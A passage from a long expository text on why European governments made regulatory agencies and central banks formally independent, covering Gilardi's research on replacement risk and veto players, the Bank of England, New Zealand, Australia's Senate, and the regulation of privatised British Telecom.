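| 0.03 (Austria) | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 (mean) | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 0.39 (peak) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
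| 0.57 (France) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Raising the risk of losing office from Austria's level to the mean adds about 0.21 to a regulator's score. Raising it further, to the level where the score peaks, adds only another 0.04, and at France's level the score is 0.06 below the peak. Delegation therefore does not keep rising with alternation, but frequent alternation does not discourage it either, because a regulator still scores much higher at France's level of risk than at Austria's.

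Two other influences are of similar size. Going from the fewest veto players in the data to the most lowers the predicted score by about 0.20. A utility regulator scores 0.32 more than a food or environmental regulator in the same country, which fits the need to reassure investors who cannot move their assets elsewhere. The regression explains only 41 per cent of the variation, so there are many exceptions. Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69, for example, and Spain's electricity regulator 0.44.

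The fall after the peak is the weakest part of the result. Gilardi reran the regression with each of the three measures of veto players separately. With Witold Henisz's measure, the peak is at 0.36 and the bend in the curve is statistically significant. With the measure from the Database of Political Institutions, the peak is at 0.40, but the bend is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With Tsebelis's own count, the bend is not significant either, and the estimated peak is at 0.64, which is higher than any country's risk. Using that count, independence keeps rising as risk increases, but more and more slowly.

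The curve's unstable shape is not surprising, because the 106 regulators share only seventeen values of replacement risk, one per country. Gilardi was in effect fitting a curve to seventeen points. Replacement risk and its square also have a correlation of 0.975 across the sample, which makes a curve hard to distinguish from a straight line.

Another problem, which Gilardi acknowledges, is that the forty-year average does not show how much risk a government faced when it created an agency. Most of the agencies date from after the mid-1980s, when politics may have been quite unlike that of the 1960s. Greece, Portugal and Spain were dictatorships for part of the forty years.

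Because so many cases score zero, Gilardi also used a selection model, which estimates whether a country has an agency in a field separately from how independent that agency is. Replacement risk and veto players both predicted whether an agency existed, but neither predicted how independent the 83 existing agencies were. Among those agencies, independence differed significantly only between utilities and other fields.

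Gilardi puts little trust in this model because it works badly when the same variables appear in both stages. The result still matters for Moe's argument, which implies that founders who feared their successors would write longer terms and stricter rules on dismissal, but there is little evidence that they did. The data support the weaker claim that countries where governments of different political leanings replaced each other were more likely to have an agency at all.

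### The year an agency begins

The timing of agency creation is a better test of that claim. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, Gilardi followed the same countries and fields from about 1950 to 2002 and measured replacement risk each year. The model estimates the yearly chance that a country without an agency in a given field will create one. It also includes the country's long-run average risk, as a rough guide to how soon a defeated government could expect to return.

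The table gives Gilardi's estimates for 1995. "Constraints" are the obstacles to changing the law that veto players create.

| | Few constraints, low risk | Few constraints, high risk | Many constraints, low risk | Many constraints, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation usually rare | 1% | 7% | 2% | 4% |
| Alternation usually frequent | 3% | 6% | 4% | 3% |

Risk made the most difference in countries with few constraints and little history of alternation (the top left of the table), where a government in serious danger of replacement was about seven times as likely to create an agency as a safe one. Where constraints were many and alternation was frequent, danger made no difference or slightly lowered the chance. This is good evidence that the timing of agency creation is related to political uncertainty, and it doesn't depend on a forty-year average.

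The evidence that the prospect of a quick comeback discourages governments from delegating is weaker. For threatened governments with few constraints, the estimates differ by only one percentage point, from 7 per cent where a comeback is unlikely to 6 per cent where it is likely.

The same models show that other pressures were at work. The European directive of 1997 on telecommunications raised the estimated yearly chance from 3 to 42 per cent during the period when member states had to put it into national law. Privatising a utility raised the chance from 4 to 14 per cent. Opening a utility market to competition raised it from almost nothing to 10 per cent in countries with few constraints, and had no visible effect in countries with many. (Gilardi warns against comparing these percentages with each other directly, since each depends on the values chosen for the other variables.)

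Imitation had a large effect too. The chance of a new agency was 3 per cent when a tenth of the countries and fields of the same type already had one, 11 per cent when half did, and 33 per cent when nine-tenths did. The measure of imitation is the share of agencies that existed the year before, so it would also pick up anything else that spread across Europe at the same time, such as advice from international organisations. Gilardi does not think imitation replaced the other motives, because replacement risk and privatisation remained significant alongside it.

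When governments opened telecommunications or electricity to competition, those on the left were more likely than those on the right to create an independent regulator. If these agencies had mainly been a way for conservatives to protect their market reforms from socialists, right-wing governments should have been more likely to create them. Left-wing governments may have had more trouble convincing investors, and so a greater need for an independent regulator.

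### Do weak parties insulate in Europe?

Gilardi took the idea about comebacks from de Figueiredo, who showed that the parties most willing to make sacrifices to insulate their policies are those that rarely win. This reasoning may not apply to Western Europe.

De Figueiredo's result concerns a weak party facing a dominant rival, but replacement risk is measured for governments and countries, not individual parties. Two evenly matched parties that alternate quickly will produce a high average risk. Where one party rarely wins, the country's average is low, and that party's occasional spell in office appears as a few years of high risk. Gilardi found the 7 per cent chance, the highest in the table, under those conditions, so the pattern is at least compatible with de Figueiredo's result. But the dominant party's last years before a defeat may look the same in the data. Telling the two cases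 apart would require recording which party founded each agency and how often it had governed before.

A more serious difficulty is that de Figueiredo's model of insulation assumes nobody can remove the protection. If European governments had reasoned that way when they created regulators, the risk of losing office should have mattered most in countries with many veto players, where a successor would struggle to repeal the statute. Gilardi found instead that it mattered most in countries with few veto players, where repeal was easiest.

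Gilardi argues that veto players are a substitute for delegation. Where many parties must agree to any change, a government's policies are fairly safe after it leaves office, so it has less need of an independent agency. Gilardi reaches the same conclusion in *Delegation in the Regulatory State*, the book that grew out of these studies. This argument explains reasonably well why governments with many veto players delegate less, but not what a government with only one veto player hopes to gain from an agency that its successor can abolish. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* acknowledges this objection without settling it. Gilardi also found that central banks followed the reverse pattern before the euro, with more independence where there were more veto players.

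### British scores and German scores

Britain has one veto player by Tsebelis's count, and Switzerland has 3.87, the most in the sample. British regulators are, on paper, among the most independent in Europe, though they should be among the least if insulating regulators is pointless under a Westminster majority. Gilardi's average independence scores for Britain, Ireland, France and Sweden are far above those for Germany and Switzerland. The scores for individual British and German regulators in the 2002 study show how wide the gap was.

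| Field | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.64 | 0 (ministry) |
| Telecommunications | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Financial markets | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Food safety | 0.41 | 0 (ministry) |
| Medicines | 0.70 | 0.21 |

In *The formal independence of regulatory agencies and Varieties of Capitalism*, Guardiancich and Guidi (2014) give the Irish and Portuguese telecommunications regulators the top score of 0.83. Moe and Caldwell's prediction that Westminster governments would build simple agencies under ministers' direction therefore does not fit British and Irish statutes around 2000.

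It fails less clearly as an account of how well those statutes protect anyone, because none of the 21 questions in the index concerns how hard the statute is to amend or repeal. A seven-year term scores 0.80 whether a bare majority can abolish it or a constitution guarantees it. The index therefore omits the feature that, according to Moe and Caldwell, separates American agencies from British ones.

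The ease of repeal could even help to explain the high British scores. A government that grants independence by ordinary statute, and expects to keep its majority for some years, can take the independence back if it regrets the decision. A German governing party would have to persuade its coalition partners, and often the upper chamber as well. British ministers may therefore have granted more independence because they could withdraw it more easily. The other explanation is that British governments needed agencies more because they had fewer veto players. Both explanations predict the same scores, so Gilardi's data cannot distinguish them, but they imply very different levels of protection for an agency.

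*The Formal Independence of Regulators* does not list replacement risk by country, but the formula shows that Britain is an awkward case. Britain set up its electricity regulator in 1989, when its replacement risk was zero. The Conservatives governed without a break from 1979 to 1997, so every seven-year period that includes 1989 contains governments of one party only, and the standard deviation for that year is zero.

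Gilardi quotes Steven Vogel, who wrote that Conservative leaders in those years wanted regulators that Labour could not easily capture. If Vogel is right, political uncertainty was one of their motives, but replacement risk does not capture it at all. It measures how much governments have varied around a given year, whereas these ministers were worried about an election that might come much later. Britain's forty-year average has the same weakness, because it comes mostly from the decades before privatisation. The party in power changed in 1964, 1970, 1974 and 1979, and then not until 1997.

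### The type of market economy

Guardiancich and Guidi offer a different reason for the gap between Britain and Germany. They draw on a standard distinction in political economy between liberal market economies, where firms deal with each other mainly through competition and contracts, and coordinated ones, where employers' associations, unions and banks settle many things by negotiation. In a liberal economy, investors have no network of insiders to tell them what policy will be, so they need a regulator whose decisions they can trust. In a coordinated economy, firms can partly regulate themselves. Other countries fall in between, with companies that are powerful but badly organised. Guardiancich and Guidi expected the state to act as broker there and to keep control of regulation.

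They tested this on 102 of Gilardi's regulators in sixteen countries, leaving out Luxembourg for lack of data. They measured coordination by how centrally employers and unions bargain over wages and by how often workers change jobs. Predicted independence followed a U-shape, falling from 0.74 in the most liberal economies to 0.36 in the middle, then rising to 0.47 in the most coordinated.

Britain was the only country with a low coordination score, so the high left-hand side of the U depends on Britain alone. Britain also has the fewest veto players, so these data cannot show whether low coordination or few veto players produced its independent regulators. Guardiancich and Guidi cite studies of Canada and New Zealand that report similarly independent agencies. But both countries have liberal economies and British-style parliaments, so they do not separate the two explanations either.

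Guardiancich and Guidi also used these regressions to partly retest Gilardi's findings. They recalculated replacement risk for 1990 to 2002 from a newer database of parties and governments, instead of using the forty-year average. Regulators were again significantly more independent in countries with higher risk. France and Italy had the highest risk, which Guardiancich and Guidi use to explain why regulators there were more independent than the type of economy would suggest. They did not include the square of replacement risk, so they did not test whether the effect weakens when risk is highest.

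In the later analysis, veto players no longer made a significant difference, and the estimate changed sign. That analysis used only the measure from the Database of Political Institutions, and Gilardi had also found no significant effect with that measure alone, so this is not a failed replication. The link between veto players and weaker formal independence therefore depends on how one counts veto players, as does the bend in replacement risk.

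Germany's low scores may owe as much to its law as to its form of capitalism. Guardiancich and Guidi cite the view that Germany's constitutional principle of democracy requires ministers to supervise the administration, which leaves little room for independent agencies. They add that German regulators seem to be quite independent in practice. If so, the low scores partly reflect constitutional limits on what the legislature can write into law, rather than a lack of fear among German governments about their successors.

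The explanation also fits some fields better than others. The U-shape is clear in food safety, with Britain at 0.41, intermediate countries averaging 0.09 and coordinated ones 0.24, but it disappears among competition authorities. In an earlier study of the competition authorities of all 27 EU members in 2009, Guidi found that those in countries with intermediate coordination were the most independent.

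### Later measures of independence

Gilardi's scores cover the years around 2001 to 2003, and governments have since created, merged and reformed many agencies. Germany, which scored zero for electricity, made its telecommunications regulator responsible for the sector a few years later, under pressure from a 2003 European directive. A new comparison would probably show a smaller gap between Britain and Germany, partly because of European law.

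Hanretty and Koop also questioned the index in a newer paper, *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, for which they collected data on 175 agencies around the world. They treated formal independence as a hidden trait and used statistics to see which provisions reflect it, instead of averaging the answers. They found that the method of appointing an agency's executives and the scope of its powers were unrelated to that trait. Powers alone count for a fifth of the score in Gilardi's index, so an agency with weak protections can gain up to 0.20 because it does not share its powers.

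This does not necessarily overturn the results on replacement risk, because noise in a measure usually weakens an apparent relationship rather than creating one. The problem would be more serious if countries with frequent alternation in government gave their agencies broad powers for some unrelated reason. Rerunning Gilardi's regression on the newer scores could check this.

For the Westminster argument, it matters more whether the scores predict how independent agencies are in practice. If a British statute gave its agency no protection, ministers would treat agencies with high and low scores much alike. Gilardi and Maggetti's sixteen cases seemed to suggest this was true across Europe. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) used the appointment of chief executives to measure actual independence in a larger set of West European agencies, and found that formal independence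 was a significant predictor of it. A more recent project, described in *Measuring the democratic qualities of regulatory bodies* (Policy & Politics, 2025), covered democratic qualities more broadly and again found that regulators' formal rules and everyday practice often diverge. A statute seems to influence how politicians treat an agency even in countries where they could change the law, but a high score is a poor guide to how any particular regulator will fare under a hostile government.

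## Central banks and the role of veto players

In most rich democracies, a central bank now sets interest rates without taking instructions from ministers. Legislators insulate central banks and regulators with the same devices, such as long terms and limits on dismissal. Scholars of central banks tend to side with Moe and Caldwell on veto players, arguing that independence is worth little unless several parties or institutions would have to agree before anyone could take it away. Gilardi, however, found that statutes gave regulators more independence where there were few veto players.

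### Precondition or substitute

*The Political Economy of Monetary Institutions* (Bernhard, Broz and Clark 2002) sets out in detail the usual case for an independent central bank, which starts with a government promising low inflation. Employers and unions agree wages on that basis. Once wages are fixed, the government is tempted to loosen monetary policy, which raises prices and briefly increases employment. Employers and unions expect this and build higher inflation into wages from the start, so the country gets higher inflation with no gain in employment.

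A simplified version of a model that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983 shows where veto players come in. Let p be inflation and e the inflation that wage-setters expected. The government's pay-off is

b(p − e) − p²/2.

The first term is the gain from surprising wage-setters, and the second is the harm from inflation. Whatever wage-setters expect, the government does best by choosing p = b. They know this and expect b, so there is no surprise, and the government's loss is b²/2.

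Suppose that an independent bank keeps inflation at zero, and that the government can take back control at a political loss of c. The government would gain b²/2 by taking control and setting inflation at b, again whatever wage-setters expect. The bank therefore stays independent only if c is greater than b²/2. If b is 4, the threshold is 8, so inflation stays at zero if c is 10. If c is only 5, the government takes control and inflation is 4 per cent, as it would be without the bank.

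The first view is that veto players are a precondition for delegation because they make independence difficult to withdraw. Moser (1999), in *Checks and balances, and the supply of central bank independence*, argued that independence brings benefits only if withdrawing it is difficult. Central bankers may give way if they believe the government could repeal their independence, so the government may not need to do so.

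The second view is that veto players are a substitute for delegation. Gilardi used it to explain the results for regulators, and Levy and Spiller had already applied it to utilities. Lohmann (1998) made a related argument about central banking in *Institutional Checks and Balances and the Political Control of the Money Supply*, proposing institutional checks as another way to stop governments from expanding the money supply before elections.

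Gilardi points out that the two views are hard to separate. If veto players can make a decision to delegate durable, it is unclear why they could not do the same for other decisions. One possible answer is that veto players protect statutes, and no statute sets the interest rate. A legislature can write a price formula for an electricity network into a law or a licence and leave it there for years. But interest rates need adjusting several times a year, and a finance minister who controls them can change them without asking the legislature. Having many veto players could then protect a central bank's statute from repeal but do little to restrain a minister who sets rates personally.

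### Opposite signs in the same countries

In *The Same, But Different*, Gilardi tested both views on the same seventeen West European countries. The analysis of regulators covers 100 cases, 22 of which score zero. The coefficient is 0.610 for replacement risk and −0.091 for each additional veto player on Tsebelis's count, with standard errors of 0.142 and 0.026. Both coefficients are more than three standard errors from zero. The coefficient for being a utility regulator is 0.267.

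For a utility regulator in a country with average replacement risk, these figures give a predicted score of 0.70 with Britain's single veto player and 0.44 with Switzerland's 3.87. Raising replacement risk from Austria's level to France's adds about 0.33. (The model predicts an underlying score that can fall below zero, so differences in actual scores are somewhat smaller.)

Gilardi used two measures of central banks' legal independence from before the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, one of them an average of several common indices. On both measures, central banks were more independent where there were more veto players and less independent where replacement risk was higher, the opposite of the result for regulators.

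Gilardi writes in the introduction and conclusion that central banks were less independent where replacement risk was high. One sentence in the results states the reverse, almost certainly by mistake. In that same sentence, Gilardi describes the effect as opposite to the one for regulators, and in the next, as contradicting the theory that threatened governments bind their successors.

Each country has only one central bank, so the central bank results rest on at most seventeen observations. Two or three very independent banks in countries with many veto players could account for much of the pattern.

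The pattern disappeared after Maastricht. The treaty made an independent central bank a condition of joining the single currency, so governments that wanted the euro had to grant independence however many veto players they had. Among the countries that joined, average independence rose and the differences between them shrank, which left little variation for domestic politics to explain. The pattern's disappearance therefore does not count against the precondition view. The treaty also made independence harder to revoke, since no national parliament could amend it alone.

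### Do veto players make independence work?

Other studies of central banks agree with Gilardi's about veto players. Moser found that central banks were more independent in countries with strong checks and balances, and Bernhard (1998), in *A Political Explanation of Variations in Central Bank Independence*, found the same in countries with strong second chambers. Bernhard and colleagues report scores for the legal independence of central banks in 23 developed countries between 1950 and 1989. The median was 0.34. Germany had the highest score, 0.69, and the United States scored 0.48. Both are federations with powerful second chambers.

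Bernhard explains central bank independence by conflict within the government rather than by the need to convince wage-setters. Ministers know more about monetary policy than their own backbenchers or coalition partners do, and these allies may suspect them of using that knowledge for their own ends. Handing monetary policy to an independent bank removes a source of quarrels that could bring the government down. On this account, a coalition delegates to keep itself together, whether or not it worries about its successors.

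These comparisons show where legislators granted independence, but not whether it had any effect. In *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments*, Keefer and Stasavage (2002) found that greater central bank independence reduced inflation only in countries with relatively strong checks and balances.

Countries with strong checks may also be better governed in other ways, and Keefer and Stasavage's comparison of central bank independence with fixed exchange rates helps to rule this out as the explanation. A government can also promise low inflation by tying its currency to that of a low-inflation country, and everyone can see when it breaks that promise. Keefer and Stasavage therefore expected veto players to make no difference to how well fixed exchange rates worked, and their evidence supported this. If veto players were just a sign of good government,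 they should have made both arrangements work better. Their paper *The limits of delegation* (2003) found that politicians were less likely to replace central bank governors where there were several veto players, especially when those players disagreed strongly with each other. These findings are the best evidence for the precondition view, because they cover what happened to inflation and to governors as well as what the statutes said.

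The history of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, is more complicated. According to *A State Within the State?* (Berger and de Haan, 1997), the German constitution leaves the bank's independence to parliament, which could change the Bundesbank law by a simple majority. The Allied occupation authorities set up the bank's predecessor in 1948. When they prepared to give up their powers over it, the finance minister, Fritz Schäffer, wanted the government to take control so that the bank would finance job creation. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer supported the idea at first, as did members of parliament from the governing parties and the opposition.

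A dispute over federalism stopped Schäffer. The states owned the bank's assets, shared its profits and held most of the votes on its council, and legal experts doubted that this arrangement fitted the new constitution. With the dispute unresolved, the government settled in 1951 for a provisional law that let it delay the bank's decisions for only eight days. In 1955 and 1956 Adenauer clashed publicly with the bank over higher interest rates, and voters sided with the bank. The permanent law of 1957 left the bank's independence essentially unchanged.

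Lohmann studied 115 quarters between 1960 and 1989 to see whether the Bundesbank behaved differently as its protection grew stronger or weaker. She found the bank more sensitive to political pressure when the veto players' preferences were closer together, which made a threat to its independence more believable. Vaubel, in *Comment on Susanne Lohmann*, objected to the choice of period, the control variables and the measure of money. Vaubel's theory is that council members favour the party that nominated them, so the money supply should grow faster before an election if the government's allies hold a majority on the council. Berger and de Haan report tests by Berger and Ulrich Woitek that found no partisan or electoral influence. The German data are therefore weak support for the idea that threats to repeal a central bank's independence affect its behaviour.

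### Why regulators and central banks might differ

Gilardi first checked whether central banks differ from other regulators because credibility matters more in some fields than in others, and found no support for this explanation. If it were right, utility regulators would resemble central banks, while food or medicines regulators would follow another pattern. But the results for regulators other than central banks are the same when utilities are excluded, and utility regulators still differ from central banks when Gilardi compares them directly.

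Public attitudes to inflation are a more promising explanation. Countries with many veto players may also have voters who strongly dislike inflation, and those voters may be the real reason for independent central banks. The true effect of veto players on independence would then be negative for both central banks and regulators. Gilardi cites a study by Bernd Hayo that links central bank independence to public attitudes but leaves out veto players. A study by Eelke de Jong, which used a different cultural measure, included checks and balances and found that they still mattered.

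Germany offers some support for this explanation, since public opinion held Adenauer back. But Berger and de Haan's history shows that leading politicians in both camps were ready to subordinate the central bank in the early 1950s, even though many Germans could remember two hyperinflations. They add that the Bundesbank worked to shape public opinion through its publications and press announcements, so popular support was partly a result of its independence.

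Hallerberg (2002), in *Veto Players and the Choice of Monetary Institutions*, offers an explanation that applies only to economic management. When one party governs a centralised state, voters know whom to credit for a boom, and the party controls the tools to produce one. It therefore prefers a central bank that follows its instructions. When a coalition governs, voters find it harder to tell which party manipulated the economy, so each party gains less from controlling the bank. This would produce Gilardi's pattern for central banks without affecting regulators.

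None of this explains why a higher risk of replacement went with weaker central banks. Berger and de Haan describe a possible explanation from Alex Cukierman, that a government facing defeat will delegate if it trusts its opponents to respect the bank's statute, and will otherwise increase its own control while it can. But Gilardi's regulators operated in the same countries, under the same parties, and had more independence where the risk was high. For Cukierman's explanation to hold, distrust between parties would have to reduce the independence of central banks but not that of regulators.

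The contrast may partly reflect where each kind of body started. Veto players preserve whatever law they inherit. Germany inherited an independent central bank from the Allies, while regulation in Europe mostly began inside ministries, which score zero on Gilardi's index. Many veto players would keep the bank's independence high and the regulators' independence low, even if nobody was thinking about credibility. Central bank laws did change slowly. Bernhard and colleagues report that fewer than half of 72 countries altered their bank's legal independence between 1950 and 1989. Twelve reduced it overall and thirteen increased it. Evidence from Latin America is a problem for both this explanation and the substitute view. Gilardi cites a study by Jacint Jordana and David Levi-Faur which found that countries there were more likely to create independent regulators when they had many veto players.

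Gilardi's comparison also mixes the decision to create an agency with the decision about how independent to make it. Every country in the sample had a central bank with some independence, so the central bank scores measure only the degree of independence. The scores for regulators also reflect whether an agency existed. In Gilardi's 2005 study, veto players helped to predict whether a country had an agency but not how independent existing agencies were. The evidence may therefore point to a positive effect of veto players on the independence of existing central banks and no effect on that of existing regulators, which is less puzzling than two opposite effects.

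### New Zealand in 1989 and Britain in 1997

Veto players are not strictly necessary for a government to make its central bank independent, since the Westminster governments of Britain and New Zealand both did so. New Zealand was an even purer Westminster case than Britain, with a single chamber and an electoral system that usually gave one party a majority.

New Zealand's Labour government passed the Reserve Bank Act in 1989, a year before it lost office. Its reformers wanted to stop any future minister from running monetary policy as Robert Muldoon, the prime minister before Labour took office, had done. The Act made price stability the bank's main aim and required the minister and the governor to publish an agreed target. A government could override the aim for up to a year at a time, but only by a public order. The opposition National Party voted for the Act and kept it after winning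 the 1990 election.

Political uncertainty explains the British case less well. Labour had just won a majority of 179 when it gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, so it had little reason to fear an early defeat. It did need to reassure investors, many of whom remembered the inflation of the 1970s. Yields on long-dated government bonds fell on the news, which suggests that investors expected the arrangement to last even though any later Parliament could reverse it. The Bank of England Act 1998 left the inflation target to the Treasury and allowed the Treasury to take back control of interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, with Parliament's approval.

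Bernhard's *Banking on Reform* argues that parties adopt an independent central bank when internal conflict threatens their hold on office. This helps explain how a single-party government can behave like a coalition, and it fits New Zealand, where Labour was bitterly divided over economic policy. It is harder to apply to a British government with such a large majority. Inflation also influenced both reforms, and Romelli (2021) finds that changes to central bank laws tend to follow periods of high inflation.

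Later governments made many changes but left the central banks in charge of interest rates. In New Zealand, successive governments widened the inflation target and then raised its lower limit. A Labour-led coalition added employment to the bank's aims in 2018 and moved decisions from the governor to a committee. A National-led coalition removed the employment aim in December 2023, within weeks of taking office. In 2025 the governor, Adrian Orr, resigned during a dispute over the bank's funding, and the finance minister set an operating budget about a quarter lower than the previous year's.

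In Britain, the Conservatives opposed the Bank of England's independence in 1997 but accepted it in 2000, ten years before they returned to office. In 2012 their coalition with the Liberal Democrats gave the Bank more powers, including the supervision of banks. In a 2021 letter, the chancellor added support for the move to net-zero emissions to the Bank's remit. During her 2022 campaign to become prime minister, Liz Truss promised to review the Bank's mandate, but her government fell after a bond market crisis and the review never took place. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the 2 per cent inflation target.

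Berger and de Haan distinguish between a central bank's freedom to choose its goals and its freedom to choose how to reach them. They cite research in which only the second was significantly related to inflation. British and New Zealand ministers kept control of the goals, so a new government could change the bank's priorities without attacking its independence. This probably helped the arrangement survive, but it also makes that survival weaker evidence that the banks were insulated from politics than it seems.

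In the earlier model's terms, c must have been high in both countries even though neither had a veto player to raise it. Investors can sell a government's bonds within hours of a threat to the central bank, raising its borrowing costs, and a government that attacked the reform would have had few allies once the main opposition party had accepted it. A food safety or environmental regulator has no equivalent of the bond market. The two cases show that independence can last without veto players, but they give much less reason to expect it to last at agencies whose weakening would go unnoticed for years.

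### A parliament with a strong second chamber

In Australia's British-style system, a government needs a majority only in the House of Representatives to hold office, but almost every law also needs the consent of the second chamber, the Senate. Voters elect senators by proportional representation, so governments rarely control the Senate. Since 1981, only John Howard's government has controlled it, from 2005 to 2007.

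In 2014 Tony Abbott's government tried to abolish the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which the previous Labor government had set up to oversee privacy and freedom of information. The bill passed the lower house but lapsed because the government lacked the votes in the Senate.

The government had cut the agency's funding in the meantime. Its Canberra office closed, and the commissioner, John McMillan, worked from home for a time. One person later did the work of three commissioners. In 2016 the government gave up on abolishing the agency and restored some of its funding. The Senate had kept the statute in force, but for more than a year it could not make the government fund the work the statute required.

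The Senate's veto also has a limit. If it rejects a bill twice, at least three months apart, the government can call an election for both chambers. If the Senate rejects the bill again after the election, the two chambers vote together, and the larger lower house has most of the votes. A government would have to care a great deal about an agency to risk its seats over it. The chambers have held such a joint vote only once, in 1974.

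A second chamber can also make it harder to grant independence. In 2023, Australia's Labor government proposed abolishing the treasurer's power to overrule the Reserve Bank, a power no treasurer had ever used. The government needed more votes in the Senate, but the Greens wanted to keep the power, so it dropped that part of the plan. Parliament passed the rest of the bill in November 2024.

Mabbett and a co-author point out that the veto players who protect a central bank from interference can also block the government help it needs to rescue the banking system in a financial crisis.

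## British utility regulators after privatisation

Bond investors helped to protect the Bank of England's independence, although any new majority could have ended it. Investors also supported Britain's utility regulators, but in the regulators' early years the main opposition party wanted to return the companies they regulated to public ownership. The first of these regulators was the Office of Telecommunications (Oftel), which Parliament created in 1984 so that Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government could sell British Telecom (BT). Similar offices for gas, water and electricity followed within six years.

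### Fear of Labour, or the need for buyers

In the best-known explanation of Oftel's independence, which Gilardi quotes, Steven Vogel says the Conservatives feared that Labour would capture the regulators. Vogel adds that the Conservatives believed in separating regulation from policy, and that a governing party would like to fill the bureaucracy with its own people and keep the other side's out.

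The Conservatives had reason to fear a Labour government. In October 1984, a month before BT's shares went on sale, Labour's conference called for the company to be renationalised, with compensation that allowed for "no speculative gain". Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, cite this threat from BT's share prospectus, which described the opposition's attitude.

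The government sold the shares in a way that made the threat harder to carry out. It charged 130 pence a share but asked for only 50 pence at once, and by the end of the first day these part-paid shares were trading at about 95 pence. More than two million individuals bought some, whereas Britain had 1.6 million shareholders the year before. Spiller and Vogelsang argue that the low price helped protect the privatisation, because a Labour government that took back BT would be taking it from a great many voters. According to the IEA's *A Review of Privatisation and Regulation Experience in Britain*, Thatcher's broader aim was for Britain to have more shareholders than trade union members.

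In December 1991, when Labour looked as if it might win the next year's election, John Major's government cut its remaining stake in BT from 47.7 to 21.8 per cent. Spiller and Vogelsang think it did so partly to make privatisation harder to undo.

All this is good evidence that the Conservatives wanted to tie Labour's hands, but it concerns who owned BT. The evidence about Oftel itself suggests that ministers were more concerned with reassuring investors. One of the regulator's two main duties was to make sure that telephone companies could finance their services. Spiller and Vogelsang write that ministers wanted an independent regulator to build a reputation with the future buyers of gas, water and electricity companies. They think ministers chose Bryan Carsberg, an accounting professor, as the first director general for the same reason.

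Oftel's statute was a rather weak defence against a Labour government. It put one person in charge, and a single minister appointed that person for up to five years and could dismiss them only for misconduct or incapacity. Carsberg's first term was just three years, so it would end in 1987, a year before the latest date for an election. The Conservatives could renew it before then, and Carsberg did stay until 1992. But a government whose main fear was a Labour-appointed regulator would probably have given him the full five years from the start.

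The two motives may be impossible to separate completely, because investors were afraid of Labour. Anyone who had read the prospectus needed reassurance about the next government much more than about Thatcher's. The record does not show much effort to protect Oftel for its own sake.

### How to change a licence

An investor in 1984 still had reason to doubt that Oftel would be allowed to treat BT fairly. A later parliamentary majority could replace the regulator or its statute. British courts rarely overturned a regulator's decision on its merits, but they had a long tradition of upholding contracts. Levy and Spiller argued that Britain made its promises believable by putting the important ones into each company's licence, which the courts would treat much like a contract. They called this device a "technology of commitment", according to the legal article *UK utility regulation*, which examines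 their argument through five court cases.

BT's licence capped its prices. Each year the average price of a basket of services could rise by no more than retail price inflation minus a fixed number, X. With inflation at 5 per cent and X at 3, the average price could rise by up to 2 per cent. Oftel had to amend the licence to tighten the cap. Spiller and Vogelsang explain how the 1984 Act let it do so.

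The director general proposed a change to BT's licence. If BT agreed, the trade secretary had 14 days to object by referring the agreement to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the competition authority of the time. The Commission decided whether the agreement was against the public interest. If it was, the old licence stayed in force. Otherwise, the trade secretary had to accept the change. The referral guarded against a regulator who had grown too close to the company.

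If BT refused, the director general could drop the proposal or refer it to the Commission, which took about six months to decide. The minister could block a reference only on grounds of national security. The director general could amend the licence without BT's consent only if the Commission found both that the existing terms were against the public interest and that the proposed change would serve it. Otherwise the licence stayed the same, and the Commission could not impose terms of its own.

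Spiller and Vogelsang use a simple model to show why this procedure would slow down a new government. In an example with invented numbers, BT's average price is on a scale from 0 to 10. The Commission prefers 2, the director general 3, a Conservative minister 6 and BT 10. The current price is 8. The minister likes 4 as much as 8, since both are two points from 6, and would block anything below 4 if doing so had no downside. The director general therefore proposes 4. BT agrees because it would lose if the case went to the Commission.

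A Labour minister who wants a price of 0 then takes office. This minister will not block any proposal, so the director general proposes 3. The price falls one point further than it would have under the Conservatives, but no lower, because only the director general can propose a change. To reduce it further, the minister has to wait for the terms of the director general and the Commission's members to end and then replace them.

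A hostile minister could do more harm if prices fell too far. Suppose rising costs leave the price worth only 2.5. The director general and BT would agree to raise it to 3, but the minister could refer the agreement to the Commission, which prefers 2.5. BT was protected because its price cap expired, after five years at first and later after four. If nobody had agreed a new cap by then, BT could charge what it liked.

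BT also benefited from the presence of Mercury, the only competitor that the government had licensed to build a national network. The regulator could not force BT to charge very low prices without driving away Mercury's customers.

By 1993 Oftel had amended BT's licence four times, always with the company's consent, though that consent was not entirely free. X rose from 3 to 4.5, then to 6.25 and 7.5, and in 1992 Carsberg told BT of the last increase only on the night before announcing it. If BT refused, he would ask the Commission for an inquiry so wide that it might recommend breaking up the company, so BT gave in. But the Commission was an obstacle for the regulator too. In 1989 it rejected Oftel's proposal on premium-rate chat lines, and Oftel's lawyers advised against going ahead alone.

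All these episodes took place under Conservative governments, so they could not show what would happen after an election defeat. Spiller and Vogelsang describe the safeguards as weak pillars that supported each other. In their view, the weakest point was that Parliament had created the amendment procedure by an Act and could change it by another. They still expected the system to survive a Labour victory.

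### Labour takes its share

By the time Labour won the election in May 1997, it no longer wanted to renationalise the utilities. IPPR's *The Regulatory State*, written by an adviser to the new government, describes how people on the centre-left had spent the years since 1992 working out how to regulate the private companies better.

Labour's manifesto promised a one-off windfall tax on the privatised utilities, and its first budget, in July 1997, set the rate at 23 per cent of the amount by which the Conservatives had underpriced each company. To find that amount, the Treasury multiplied a company's average annual profit over its first four years after privatisation by nine, then subtracted the price at which the government had sold it. For example, a company that sold for £1 billion and then made £200 million a year would have been valued at £1.8 billion, so it would have owed 23 per cent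 of £800 million, or £184 million. The tax raised about £5.2 billion, which paid for a programme to get unemployed people into work.

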